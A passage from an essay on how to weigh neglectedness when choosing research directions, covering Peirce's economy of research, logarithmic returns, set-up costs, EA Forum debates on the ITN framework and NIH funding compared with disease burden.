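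The model assumes that a solution exists. When a reader raised this, the author answered that we can multiply the value of the work by the probability that the problem is soluble.

### How much effort each direction should get

The *weight* of a direction, w, is its importance multiplied by its tractability. If the weight stays the same as people join, the marginal value of another researcher in a direction with x researchers is w/x. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* attributes this assumption to Cotton-Barratt's talk "Prospecting for Gold". Adding up the marginal values gives a total of w × ln(x) plus a constant. Each doubling of the number of researchers then does the same amount of good, so going from 10 researchers to 20 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

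Now suppose we have T researchers and want to make the sum of w × ln(x) over all directions as large as possible. By Peirce's rule, w/x must be the same in every direction, so the number of researchers must be proportional to the weight:

good effort = T × w / (sum of the weights)

If we solve this for w and divide by the number of researchers actually there, we get

marginal value = (sum of the weights / T) × (good effort / actual effort)

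The first bracket is the same for every direction, so marginal value is proportional to good effort divided by actual effort. This ratio equals 1 / (1 − relative neglect). A newcomer to a direction with half the researchers it should have does twice as much good as a newcomer to a direction with the right number. If the direction has 5% of the researchers it should have, she does 20 times as much.

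These multiples depend on the logarithm. The table shows them for other kinds of returns, again compared with a direction that has the right number of researchers:

| Shortfall | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns | Peirce's model, large error | Peirce's model, small error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 20 | 89 | 400 |

Square-root returns would follow from a law that Rescher proposed and Mapping Ignorance summarises. Under this law, if a science has produced Q findings of at least routine quality, about √Q of them are important. If findings increase in proportion to effort, important findings increase as the square root of effort. (Rescher also thought that findings take more effort over time, so returns would diminish faster.) The figures for Peirce's model come from his urgency formula. Probable error is inversely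 proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so urgency is inversely proportional to effort to the power of 1.5 while the error is large, and to effort squared when it is small.

Limited evidence supports the logarithmic model. The 2022 post reports that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year, while the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially. Returns to effort in mathematics therefore look logarithmic. But earlier proofs may have made later ones easier, and other fields may behave differently.

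All four curves make a newcomer more valuable where the shortfall is larger, but by very different amounts. If two directions have different curves, the one with the larger percentage shortfall isn't always much better. By the figures in the table, a newcomer to a field that follows Peirce's model and has a 50% shortfall can be worth nearly as much as one to a field with square-root returns and a 95% shortfall.

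### Five directions

In this example, 100 researchers work on five directions, A to E. D is worthless. E has a 5% chance of deserving a weight of 40, so its expected weight is 2.

With plain logarithms, the marginal value of E is 2/0, which is infinite. A researcher who followed the formula would join any empty direction with the slightest chance of being useful. We can avoid this by using w × ln(1 + x) for the value of each direction, which makes the marginal value w / (1 + x):

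| Direction | Weight | Researchers now | Good effort | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 50 | 0.82 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 30 | 2.73 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 19 | 0.65 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At the rounded good-effort figures, A, B, C and E all have the same marginal value, about 0.98. D gets no researchers, because even the first would achieve nothing.

B is the best choice for a newcomer, even though it already has ten people and D and E have none. By headcount, D and E look equally neglected and B comes third. By relative neglect, E comes first at 100% and B second at about 66%, but adding the one researcher E lacks would do less good than adding an eleventh person to B.

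The marginal values in the table are for a very small amount of extra effort. A whole extra researcher would add 0.81 units in A, 2.61 in B, 0.63 in C, none in D and 1.39 in E, so the order is the same. If newcomers arrive one at a time from outside, the first eleven should join B before anyone joins E.

A newcomer does more than three times as much good in B as in A. But distributing all 100 researchers optimally would raise the total good by only about 4%, because the surplus researchers in A and C are already doing useful work.

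The advice about E is much less reliable than the advice about A, B and C. If E's chance of success were 10% instead of 5%, its first researcher would add 2.77 units and E would be the best choice. Few people could tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance in a direction that nobody has tried. The 1 in the formula, which keeps the value of the first work from being infinite, is also a guess. It could be five researchers or a quarter of one. With five, the marginal value of E falls to 0.4, below A, B and C, and with a quarter it rises to 8, above all of them. The constant matters much less for A, B and C because of how many researchers they already have.

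### Set-up costs

Even the adjusted formula assumes that the first researcher in a direction does more than anyone who follows, which Peirce didn't believe. In his note he mentions initial expenses that come before knowledge becomes cheap, and in later remarks, also in *Volume 7*, he wrote that the first additions to knowledge cost more than they return.

Saulius Šimčikas came to a similar view in *A cause can be too neglected* (2020), after looking into the welfare of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Almost nobody worked on these problems, and he had counted that as an advantage. But anyone who started would have to build the knowledge from nothing, found an organisation staffed by beginners, and persuade donors to care about something they had never heard of. By contrast, someone who wants to support a suicide hotline can fund people who already know how to run one.

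Suppose another empty direction, F, has a weight of 30, but its first five researchers only do set-up work. One person who joins F alone achieves nothing. Ten people who join together achieve 30 × ln(6), about 54 units, or 5.4 each. If the same ten joined B, they would add 1.9 each. A funder who can pay for ten researchers should therefore choose F, but a single researcher whom nobody will follow should choose B. A commenter on Šimčikas's post suggested accounting for this by defining neglectedness by the increase from an investment of the size we are prepared to make, instead of the percentage increase from one more person or dollar.

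The value of one more researcher depends heavily on whether others will follow. Feng argues that investment in a little-known area may attract other donors, whose contributions then count towards the first investor's impact. Cotton-Barratt assumed for simplicity that other people's funding doesn't respond. He thought this was about right in the short term, but expected that over longer periods new money might attract more funding, or eventually displace it as the remaining opportunities got worse. A researcher who starts work in F is betting that doing so will attract more funding.

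Getting started in a new area is sometimes easier than it looks, because people can bring skills from elsewhere. Another commenter expected existing expertise in animal welfare to help with baitfish. Šimčikas agreed that campaigners could use their experience of lobbying legislators, but thought their methods for pressuring companies wouldn't work here, because the companies' customers don't care about fish.

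Šimčikas called set-up costs "only a minor argument" against new causes, because the first work also shows whether a cause is promising. The table leaves out this benefit for E. If E's first researcher found that the direction works, E's weight would rise from 2 to 40, and the marginal value of a second researcher would be 40/2 = 20, over seven times that of joining B.

Peirce's advice on spending a new research fund takes account of set-up costs in both existing and new fields. He thought people who already had training and instruments should carry on while those lasted, but that most of the new money should open up new fields, which would probably be more profitable and stay profitable for longer. He was advising someone with a whole fund to spend, who could pay the set-up costs and still have money left for research.

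### Increasing returns and thresholds

Set-up costs are one source of increasing returns, where each further unit of effort does more good than the one before. Feng gives two others. Some things, such as technical standards and social norms, become more useful as more people adopt them. People also learn from experience, which makes later efforts more efficient. Feng expects diminishing returns where the benefits are modular, additive and independent, as with bed nets. Feng thinks most real cases follow an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, rapid growth and then a slow finish.

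Feng's main example is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar produces only about 7% of the world's electricity. Feng argues that further investment lowers costs and helps build the storage and grid connections that make the next solar plant more useful. Anyone who chose geothermal energy over solar because of the $386 billion would overlook these effects.

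Solar may well have a shortfall, but that doesn't mean it has increasing returns, where the next billion dollars would do more good than the last billion did. With a 7% share, solar has room to grow, but that would also be true under diminishing returns.

Where returns increase, Peirce's rule can give the worst possible answer. *Replace neglectedness* (2023) objects that someone who always joined the smallest of several equally worthwhile protests would help to prevent any of them from reaching a critical mass. Suppose 100 people are available for two protests, and each protest needs 80 people to have any effect. If they split evenly, the marginal value of one more person is equal in both, as the rule requires, but it is zero and the protesters achieve nothing. If 80 go to one protest, it succeeds. When returns increase, we have to compare whole divisions of effort, because moving a few people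 may gain nothing even though moving many would gain a lot.

The post proposes replacing neglectedness with "leverage", a term from Will MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, to refer directly to the difference one more person makes. This avoids the mistake about protests, but it doesn't help us estimate that difference. A researcher would still need to know how many people already work on a problem and how many are needed.

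*Against neglectedness* raises a related problem about research that is worth little until it is complete, such as developing a vaccine. If the vaccine needs a fixed amount of work, the hard parts contribute as much as the easy parts, so the author sees little role for diminishing returns. In Cotton-Barratt's model, expected returns still diminish if we don't know how much work the vaccine needs. Even if we do know, an extra year of work speeds up the vaccine less when more people are working on it. If the vaccine needs exactly 1,000 researcher-years, an extra year of work brings it forward by about five weeks when ten people are working on it, but by less than four days when 100 are.

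The first answer fails when we know roughly where the threshold is. A commenter on the 2022 post described logarithmic returns as a starting assumption for people who know little about a problem, and gave Covid vaccines as a case where people knew more. When the virus appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. But raising spending from $1 million to $2 million obviously would not have produced a vaccine and delivered it to billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have.

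The formulas also assume that the value of working in one direction doesn't depend on work in the others. Peirce noticed in *§23. Economy of Research* that this is often wrong. Having one kind of knowledge makes a second kind less worth pursuing if the first can replace it, and more worth pursuing if the two are useful only in combination. *Replace neglectedness* gives an example of the second case, protection against disasters that could end humanity. Suppose we face two independent dangers, each with a 50% chance of killing everyone. Our chance of surviving both is 25%. Removing one danger raises it to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points, and removing the other then raises it to 100%, a gain of 50. The amount of effort that would be good against one danger therefore depends on how much people are doing about the other.

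Money and people can complement each other in a similar way. In reply to *Against neglectedness*, a commenter from 80,000 Hours suggested measuring effort by the square root of funding multiplied by the square root of talent. On this measure, the next person to join an area might add more value if the area has received a lot of money but no new people. Whether they do depends on how quickly returns diminish. If value grows with the logarithm of combined effort, the extra money doesn't change the marginal value of another person, because it increases how much that person adds to combined effort but makes each unit of effort less valuable, and the two effects cancel exactly. If value grows with the square root of combined effort, the extra money raises the marginal value of another person.

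Returns should diminish most if researchers take the best opportunities first, and *Against neglectedness* gives reasons to doubt that they do. In a list of 76 British animal charities, it found only four that appeared to focus on factory farming, which the author thinks most effective altruists would consider by far the most important current problem in the area. A reply in the comments pointed out that returns still diminish if everyone else chooses at random. Other people take some of the best opportunities by chance, so a newcomer who can recognise the best remaining opportunity will find a worse one in a crowded area, though still better than if the others had chosen carefully.

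### How much tractability varies

Of the two parts of a direction's weight, tractability is usually harder to estimate than importance. The 2022 post argues that this often matters less than people think, because most problems are within a factor of 100 of each other in tractability. (The scales that 80,000 Hours uses allow solvability to vary by a factor of 10,000, neglectedness by a factor of a million and scale by a factor of 100 million.)

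The argument starts from a typical problem, where doubling the effort gives a 10% chance of a solution. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, for the same chance. The author thinks that most problems which can be solved in theory are easier than that, and that 1,000 times the resources would give us a much better than 10% chance of settling even the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open question about prime numbers. If a problem were ten times more tractable than the typical one, a single doubling would practically solve it, and large neglected problems are seldom that easy. So the tractability of most problems is within a factor of ten of the typical one.

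The author lists three kinds of exception. Some problems can't be solved even in theory, and D may be one of these. For others, nobody has any idea how to begin. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no "attack". Other problems don't have logarithmic returns. The effort needed to clear a pile of rubbish from a garden, for instance, is roughly proportional to the size of the pile.

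One commenter asked whether the argument assumes its own conclusion. The author replied that it assumes only that a problem's tractability doesn't change much as people work on it, and that the limited range across different problems follows from this. Another commenter thought the assumption fails where hardly anyone is working. They had studied adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisation working on it that a donor could fund. Doubling resources means very little when nobody can receive the money. So the claim is weakest for directions with the fewest researchers, which are the ones that look most attractive by headcount.

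A 100-fold range in tractability is still too wide to settle most choices. In the five-direction example, B has 3.3 times the marginal value of A, but A would be the better choice if we had overestimated B's tractability by a factor of four. The claim is more useful against the common excuse that a larger problem may be much less tractable. In the post's example, one cause is 300 times larger than another, and someone suggests that the larger one may also be 100 times less tractable. That would put the two at opposite ends of the range, so anyone who suggests it should have a specific reason, such as the lack of any plan of attack.

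### Objections to the neglectedness term

Some critics call the neglectedness term redundant because the units in the formula cancel. *Against neglectedness* compares the percentages to the number of dragons in Westeros, the setting of *Game of Thrones*. We could multiply and divide the good done per dollar by that number without changing the answer. If we know all three factors, we also know what an extra researcher would achieve, and we could have estimated that directly.

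This is correct as algebra. A commenter replied that people use the factors because they are easier to estimate and compare than the final figure. For instance, two health programmes may do similar amounts of good per patient but differ greatly in how much more money they can use. In research, whether the factors help depends on what the person choosing knows. Someone who has worked in B for years may be able to list the experiments she would run and judge what they are worth, in which case she can ignore the headcount. Someone outside the field can't do that, but she can find out that 10 people work in B and 60 in A, and roughly guess how important each is.

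*Against neglectedness* also calls the formula ill-formed because it divides by zero when nobody works on a problem. Any increase from zero is an infinite percentage, so tractability is undefined. The commenter conceded that the formula works only when the addition is small compared with existing effort, and suggested using absolute amounts otherwise. For a direction nobody works on, we would ask how much of the problem one researcher or one team would solve, and how much good that would do. The expression w × ln(1 + x) also avoids dividing by zero, but its value for such a direction depends on the arbitrary constant.

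The post also objects that the percentage increase depends on what other people gave earlier. A $100 donation to a charity that has received $100,000 is a 0.1% increase, while a $200 donation to one that has received $1 million is only a 0.02% increase. The post treats earlier contributions as irrelevant to what we mean by solving a problem. But if returns diminish, earlier contributions affect how much the next one will achieve, which is why the formula includes them. If returns don't diminish, the tractability term has to rise with the budget to offset the smaller percentage increase, and people who assign tractability scores by intuition probably don't make that correction.

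The main complaint is about how people use the term "neglectedness". 80,000 Hours' profile of climate change listed the US government's spending of roughly $8 billion a year as one argument against working on the problem. A commenter replied that returns might not start to diminish until spending reached $10 billion. Under logarithmic returns they diminish from the start, but the strength of the argument still depends on how much spending would be good. If the right amount were $80 billion, another dollar would do ten times as much good as a dollar added to a problem that already has the right amount of funding. If the right amount were $4 billion, it would do half as much.

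## What other people's lack of interest shows

The formulas for marginal value divide a direction's weight by the number of people in it, so a low headcount makes a newcomer look more useful. The formulas take the weight as given, but a newcomer has to guess it, and the headcount may also be evidence about the weight. If other researchers looked at a direction and left, they may have found that it is worth little.

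In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky retells an economists' joke about this. One economist points out a $20 bill on the street, and the other replies that it can't be real, because somebody would have picked it up already. A bill on a quiet street may well be real, but one that has been lying on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours is probably fake or glued down. Yudkowsky's research example is his own field, AI alignment, which studies how to design AI systems that stay safe as they become more capable. Before 2015 almost nobody worked on it, while a great many people worked on making AI more capable. He asks whether he should have inferred from academics' inactivity that there was no productive work to do. That depends on whether academics would have taken up such work if it existed.

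### How often other people find the good opportunities

GiveWell once expected to find many excellent projects without funding, because it thought donors mostly chased good stories. In GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency* (2013), Karnofsky reported that such projects had been much harder to find than he expected. In 2012 GiveWell had picked out meta-research, the study of how researchers do their work, as promising and possibly ignored, since it knew of no major foundation in the area. A closer look turned up several. Asteroid impacts sounded far-fetched enough to put donors off, yet tens of millions of dollars were going into asteroid detection. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had run a programme on biological threats and closed it after US government spending on biodefence rose from about $50 million in 2000 to $1.09 billion in the 2010 budget. (The foundation claimed some credit for the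 increase, which GiveWell didn't find convincing.)

Karnofsky concluded that it is nearly impossible to find a promising idea that everyone ignores, though many may be underfunded compared with others. In the comments, Brian Tomasik replied that it isn't surprising to find somebody working on any given cause, and that this doesn't mean the cause has enough. Karnofsky answered that GiveWell had found major funders in every promising cause it looked into, although nobody seemed to have surveyed all causes systematically. Something must therefore be drawing people towards promising areas that others ignore, and foundation staff often told GiveWell that they felt this pull. The stronger it is, the more likely that a long-standing gap has a good explanation.

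If ordinary donors ignore a cause, that is weak evidence against it, but it is stronger evidence if a well-staffed foundation has examined the cause and turned it down. *How efficient is the charitable market* answers people who took Karnofsky to mean that charity works like an efficient financial market, which he didn't believe. When GiveWell's founders first asked charities for evidence of their effects, some replied that no donor had ever asked before. It is therefore easy to outdo the average donor, but GiveWell found it surprisingly hard to improve on the Gates Foundation's work in global health.

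### Caring K times as much as society

Other people may also stay away because they want different things. In 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact*, Paul Christiano worked out how much someone with unusual values gains from this. Suppose you value one unit of some output X, such as a given reduction in animal suffering, as much as a basket B of other good things, while society values K units of X as much as B. You then care K times as much about X as society does.

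The model assumes that society follows Peirce's rule by its own values, so all its investments give the same return at the margin. Since society values basket B and K units of X equally, they must cost the same. You value each unit of X as much as a basket, so by your values, spending on X does K times as much good as spending on other things.

The note's example is someone who would spend ten times as much as the average person to prevent the same amount of animal suffering, so K is 10. If $1,000 buys either a basket or ten units of relief for animals, she gets the equivalent of ten baskets by spending it on animals. All else equal, she should expect work on animal suffering to be about ten times as effective as other investments. Christiano thought the argument would also apply to politicians deciding where to use their political capital, and to academics deciding which issues to lend their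 reputation to.

If society spreads its effort as the model assumes, the return is ten times as high whether 20 or 20,000 people work on animal suffering. If returns are logarithmic, we can still convert K into a shortfall. Suppose society devotes 1% of its effort to animals. Someone who gives them ten times the weight would devote about 9%, so by her values the work is 89% neglected.

The result holds only for opportunities that society almost takes. If society wouldn't consider an opportunity, its return by society's values could be anywhere below the usual level. If the return is 5% of that level, the opportunity is half as good as ordinary spending for someone who cares ten times as much as society does. For an empty direction, K is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate, provided that society has judged the facts correctly. Christiano noted an exception, which is that society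 may avoid an opportunity because of a drawback you consider trivial, and then the return could be very high.

K also has to be measured against the *marginal investor*, the person who cares least about a cause and still finds it worth funding. Suppose you care about animals ten times as much as the average person, and the least committed funder of animal charities cares five times as much as the average person. Your K is then only 2. The people already in an area are likely to care about it more than the public does, so comparing yourself with the public will usually exaggerate your advantage.

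The same variety of views matters when a change has costs. Suppose the costs and benefits of a new regulation nearly cancel by society's values, so society would accept it but wouldn't push for it. To someone who values the benefits more highly, the regulation seems to offer a gain at almost no cost, and the simple model would make her return infinite. But others who share some of her values have probably been pushing for such regulations already. The note concludes that her return is at least as good as the simple analysis implies, though not necessarily far better.

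To estimate K, we would ideally look at how people trade X against other things. Where such trades are rare, we can build an estimate from parts. The note's example is a disaster that would do $1 billion of damage and kill a thousand people. If society normally pays up to $5 million to save a life, preventing the disaster should be worth $6 billion to it. If society won't spend even $100 million to prevent it for certain, it isn't acting on its own values, and the neglect has some other cause. Such estimates are rough, and 80,000 Hours said it didn't yet know how much weight to give the whole consideration.

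A large K may also result from a mistake about values. Tomasik observed that someone who cares about insects nearly as much as about large animals should find many good opportunities that others have ignored. Karnofsky agreed, but pointed out that people can be wrong about their own values. If the only explanation for an ignored opportunity is that your values are extremely unusual, he thought you had some reason to doubt them, though not an overwhelming one. For example, someone who gives equal credence to her own weight of 10 and society's weight of 1 should use the average, 5.5. Tomasik replied that the right adjustment depends on how far other people are trying to answer the same question. If values are mostly arbitrary, other people's disagreement is weak evidence of a mistake.

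### When other people know more

The 2018 EA Forum post that compared a direction of 1,000 researchers with a direction of ten also contains a model in which other people may have good reasons to stay away. It keeps the logarithmic returns of the earlier formulas but splits a direction's weight into two parts:

marginal value = (P + u) / x

Here x is the number of researchers, P is the weight the newcomer perceives, and u is the part she can't see, which may be positive or negative and averages zero. She knows P and x, so she needs to work out whether x helps her guess u.

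If other people chose their directions at random, or by values unrelated to hers, the headcount x carries no information about u. Her best guess for u is then zero and the marginal value is P/x, so halving the headcount doubles the marginal value. If instead they share her values and know something about u, they will tend to choose directions where u is high, so a low headcount suggests that u is negative. The marginal value still tends to rise as the headcount falls, but less steeply.

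In the extreme case, everyone else shares her values, knows u exactly and allows for diminishing returns. They will keep switching directions until one more researcher would add the same value in every direction that already has researchers. Among those directions, headcount then gives no indication of marginal value. Empty directions are worse, because people have deliberately avoided them.

Suppose two directions, G and H, both seem to a newcomer to have a weight of 40, but G has 80 researchers and H has 20. If the headcounts reflect what informed people know, G's true weight is four times H's. With the total weight still at 80, G's is 64 and H's is 16.

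| How people chose | Marginal value in G | Marginal value in H | H compared with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| For reasons unrelated to value | 0.5 | 2 | 4 times |
| Equal chance of either | 0.65 | 1.4 | 2.2 times |
| With full knowledge and her values | 0.8 | 0.8 | the same |

The post is theoretical, so it doesn't show which row is closest to the truth for any real pair of directions. It does answer a common defence of the ITN framework, which is that the framework rates importance and tractability separately and so compares crowdedness only between causes that are otherwise alike. The newcomer did the same when she gave both directions a weight of 40, but that protects her only if nobody else knows more than she does.

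Sometimes an idea gets little interest because nobody has examined it. A commenter on the post pointed out that when a stock is cheap, many experts have examined the company and decided that it isn't worth much. When a small charitable project has little money, it may be that no expert has examined it, and someone who has studied it carefully could be among the best-informed people in the world about it. The commenter wanted more funders to publish the ideas they had examined and rejected, as GiveWell does, so that others could tell a rejected idea from one that nobody had considered.

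Christiano's model and this one both assume that other people shift their effort until returns are equal, and if K is 1, Christiano's model also gives a newcomer no advantage. The dispute is over what to conclude when a direction looks more promising than the number of people working on it would suggest. The people who stayed away may have different values, or they may know something that the newcomer doesn't.

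The 2018 model accounts for this with a factor that changes the headcount without affecting u, such as the gap between other people's values and the newcomer's. To the extent that this factor explains a low headcount, the headcount is as informative as if people had chosen at random. If H has few researchers because it would help people whom most funders care little about, the newcomer should use the top row of the table. A commenter who otherwise defended the neglectedness criterion agreed that the causes to look for are those neglected for reasons unrelated to their impact, and said that people who use the criterion well already ask why a cause is neglected.

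### Reasons for neglect that have nothing to do with value

Suppose that one in ten new ideas is good. If people are looking hard for good ideas, perhaps 5% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones will have nobody working on them. An idea that nobody is working on then has only a 0.6% chance of being good. Now suppose that an outside obstacle leaves 90% of the good ideas with nobody working on them, while the figure for bad ideas stays at 95%. The chance rises to 9.5%, close to the original 10%. Neglect is then only weak evidence against an idea, but the obstacle doesn't raise the idea's chance of being good above 10%. A newcomer still needs other grounds for thinking that the idea has value.

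Differing values are one such reason. People tend to care less about animals and about those who live far away or in the distant future. Weak incentives are another. Yudkowsky judges incentives by asking what would happen to someone who spotted a mistake. In the stock market, thousands of well-paid people compete to find mispriced shares, they soon learn whether they were right, and those who were can profit without asking permission, so he doesn't expect to beat the market. But he did believe economics bloggers who argued that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. Only the bank could change the policy, and its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, so a costly mistake could last.

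The bank changed course soon afterwards, and the economy, which had been shrinking, grew by 2.3%. Yudkowsky calls the example cherry-picked. He also found that Nobel laureates had made the same criticism, so outsiders were not the only ones who could see the opportunity. The case shows that an institution can persist in an error that informed people recognise, but it doesn't show how often outsiders who think they have found such an error are right.

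Incentives in research can be just as poor. Scientists depend on other scientists for jobs and publications, so working on a question outside any established field may do little for their careers, even if the answer would be useful. A drug company has little reason to test an old medicine against a new disease once the patent has expired, since its competitors could sell the medicine too. Before 2020, the rewards for work on pandemics were small. When Covid arrived, researchers quickly moved in from many other fields, which suggests that low rewards had been keeping them out. In 2019, though, it would have been hard to pick out pandemics from the other subjects with low rewards.

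Low prestige and fear of blame can have the same effect. *Market efficiency of philanthropy* cites a 2013 argument by Christiano that philanthropists neglect work that won't reliably look like a good idea in retrospect. A funder who must justify each grant afterwards will avoid a project with a 5% chance of an enormous success. The same page suggests that donors may underfund protection against global catastrophes because of *scope insensitivity*, the tendency to react to a very large harm much as to a smaller one.

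People may also stay out because nobody can succeed alone. For example, a campaign for a new law may achieve nothing until it has won over a majority of the legislature. If no single donor can pay for that much campaigning, each has a good reason to stay out, even when the whole campaign would be well worth its cost. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* criticises effective altruists for assuming that returns diminish and that easy opportunities remain, and connects these assumptions with the complaint that effective altruists neglect large institutions.

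Finally, a direction may have no one working on it because it is new. This explanation is easy to check, and it gets weaker each year. It isn't suspicious that nobody has applied a six-month-old technique to a given problem, but if the technique is 20 years old and known in the field, somebody has probably tried.

For some problems it is hard to find any such reason. Another contributor to the EA Forum puts forecasting, institutional decision-making and international cooperation in this group. Political scientists and economists would soon benefit from progress on these problems, and governments would benefit from using it. If the problems remain unsolved anyway, they may be very hard. But as with the Bank of Japan, the people who make the decision may not be the people who would benefit. For example, a government official who forecasts badly may not want anyone to track the accuracy of forecasts.

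The same contributor expects neglect caused by poor reasoning to be less stable than neglect caused by a lack of empathy, because people benefit personally from reasoning well. Society devoted more resources to climate change and AI as their dangers became easier to see. When neglect is likely to be temporary, publicity and early funding may do more good than a career of direct work, since others will soon join. But somebody may have to keep doing the direct work if nobody else cares about those affected.

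Such explanations are easy to invent, and people who expect to find broken systems tend to see them everywhere. Karnofsky had thought that dull or strange-sounding causes would be neglected, but the asteroid funding showed otherwise. He noted that one or two eccentric funders can turn an underfunded area into an overfunded one. So in a small area, a reason explains neglect only if it has put off nearly everyone who could have filled the gap.

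### Looking at the work directly

A newcomer who spends time finding out why nobody works on a direction could instead spend it finding out whether the direction is any good. *Against neglectedness* claims that even a shallow investigation of a cause provides much more evidence than the general rule that neglected causes are better. Christiano also accepted in his note that a detailed analysis of the actual opportunities should replace his general reasoning wherever possible. He thought people would still need the general reasoning to decide what to investigate and which skills to learn now for opportunities that nobody can yet assess.

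*tlevin's Quick takes* (2023), a running thread of short posts on the EA Forum, gives the fullest argument for looking directly at the work being done in a field. In March 2025 its author, Trevor Levin, wrote there that the concept of neglectedness had been "a disaster for EA" (effective altruism), though he called this hyperbole. As mentioned earlier, he would keep the criterion only for scanning long lists of causes. He complained that people reject good projects by saying "but that's not neglected" when they could look at the existing work and ask whether they would improve on it. Much of the money in a crowded field may be going to poor solutions, in which case the total is a bad guide to what remains undone. He added that a crowd is some evidence that a problem is worth working on.

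Levin gave two examples of projects that succeeded in crowded fields. The world spends over $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy's science programme had supported work on computational protein design that later won a Nobel Prize. American politics is also crowded, yet effective altruists had started or funded polling and message-testing that did better than that of established organisations. Levin selected these successes, and he didn't say how many projects in crowded fields had failed.

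Michael Dickens replied that he couldn't think of a good intervention that wasn't neglected. He thought "scientific research" was far too broad a category, like counting the money spent on animal shelters when asking whether helping shrimp is neglected. Karthik Tadepalli added that every neglected field lies within a larger one that isn't neglected, so a good grant in a crowded field doesn't count against the criterion. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* had made a similar point about scope. This reply answers Levin's examples but makes the criterion less useful for scanning a long list. Someone would have had to learn a good deal about protein research before knowing that protein design had room for another funder.

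Tadepalli's other reply was about displacement, where a grant pays for work that would have happened anyway. If nobody had yet done any polling on AI safety, but many think tanks planned to do it and many funders wanted to pay, one more grant would change very little, even if the polling were important and easy to do. Benjamin Tereick likewise argued that counting the other people trying to solve a problem helps to answer whether someone else will solve it. Levin conceded that this question "seems quite relevant".

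In Tadepalli's example, though, the current headcount is zero and the newcomer's money is still of little use. She needs to know who will arrive if she stays away, and the number of people already there is only a rough guide to that. Displacing other funders also wastes less than it seems to, because they can do something else. Suppose a grant does ten units of good, and there is a 90% chance that another funder would have made it. If that funder instead makes a grant worth five units, the newcomer's expected contribution is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 units, rather than one. GiveWell similarly observed that progress on malaria may lead other philanthropists to move their money to other problems.

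David Moss suggested that the choice between Levin's approach and the usual one depends on how much is known about the work. Someone comparing whole areas, without knowing what she would do in them, has to account separately for the people already working there, while someone considering a particular project can include them when she estimates what the project would add. If others are already handing out enough malaria nets in a district, her estimate of what another thousand nets would add will already be low, so she doesn't need a separate score for neglectedness.

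David Althaus, who agreed with Levin, warned that neglected topics are often more interesting, especially to people who enjoy disagreeing with the majority. He thought he had probably spent too much time on some of them, including the possibility of creating universes in a laboratory, partly because he wanted to believe that he could have a great deal of impact. A newcomer who has found a reason why others don't study a topic should therefore also check her own reasons for studying it.

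## Measuring research effort against need

Nobody can observe how much effort a research direction ought to get, so measuring neglect requires comparing actual effort with a proxy for the right amount. This is easiest in medicine, because governments publish what they spend on research into many diseases and epidemiologists estimate the harm each disease does. They measure that harm in DALYs, the lost years of healthy life that Lewis used to work out what a doctor adds.

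### Funding and disease in the United States

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of medical research. In 1999 Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe compared its 1996 spending on 29 conditions with several measures of the harm they do. Funding had no relation to the number of people with a condition or the number of new cases, and only a weak relation to the number of deaths. DALYs predicted funding best, but accounted for only 39% of the variation between conditions. AIDS and breast cancer got much more funding than their DALYs predicted.

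In *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (2011), Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues repeated the comparison with spending from 2006. By then the Institute of Medicine had advised the NIH to pay more attention to burden, but DALYs accounted for 33% of the variation in funding, slightly less than before. AIDS got $2,474 million more than its burden predicted, and diabetes got $390 million more. Depression got $719 million less than its burden predicted, injuries $691 million less, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) $613 million less.

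A disease's earlier funding from the National Institutes of Health predicted its later funding better than its burden did. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, examined 46 diseases in 2008 and 2019. Burden in 2019 accounted for 29% of the variation in that year's funding, while funding in 2008 accounted for 88%. Burden added no statistically significant explanatory power once 2008 funding was taken into account. Changes in burden and changes in funding had a correlation of only 0.08. Drug use disorders' share of the national burden grew by 58%, and their funding grew by 25%. The share due to Alzheimer's disease and other dementias grew by 4%, and their funding more than quadrupled, from $530 million to about $2.4 billion.

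The predicted amount in these studies comes from a line fitted through the NIH's own spending, so it is what the NIH typically gives a disease with that burden rather than the right amount. In 2019 a disease with twice the burden of another typically got about 46% more money. Someone who thinks it should get twice as much will draw up a different list of neglected diseases. The table shows each disease's 2019 funding divided by its US burden, using the figures that Ballreich and colleagues collected.

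| Disease | NIH funding ($ million) | DALYs lost in the US | Dollars per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 488 | 25,000 | 19,500 |
| HIV/AIDS | 3,037 | 415,000 | 7,300 |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | 2,398 | 2,027,000 | 1,200 |
| Breast cancer | 709 | 1,403,000 | 500 |
| Uterine cancer | 36 | 250,000 | 140 |
| Psoriasis | 16 | 354,000 | 45 |
| Eating disorders | 11 | 261,000 | 42 |
| COPD | 112 | 5,022,000 | 22 |

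The team picked out uterine cancer, psoriasis and eating disorders as getting much less funding than expected, but not COPD, even though it gets about half as much per DALY as psoriasis and less than a sixth as much as uterine cancer. If the NIH divided the same money among the 46 diseases in proportion to burden, COPD would get over $1.5 billion. By that standard, research on it is about 93% neglected.

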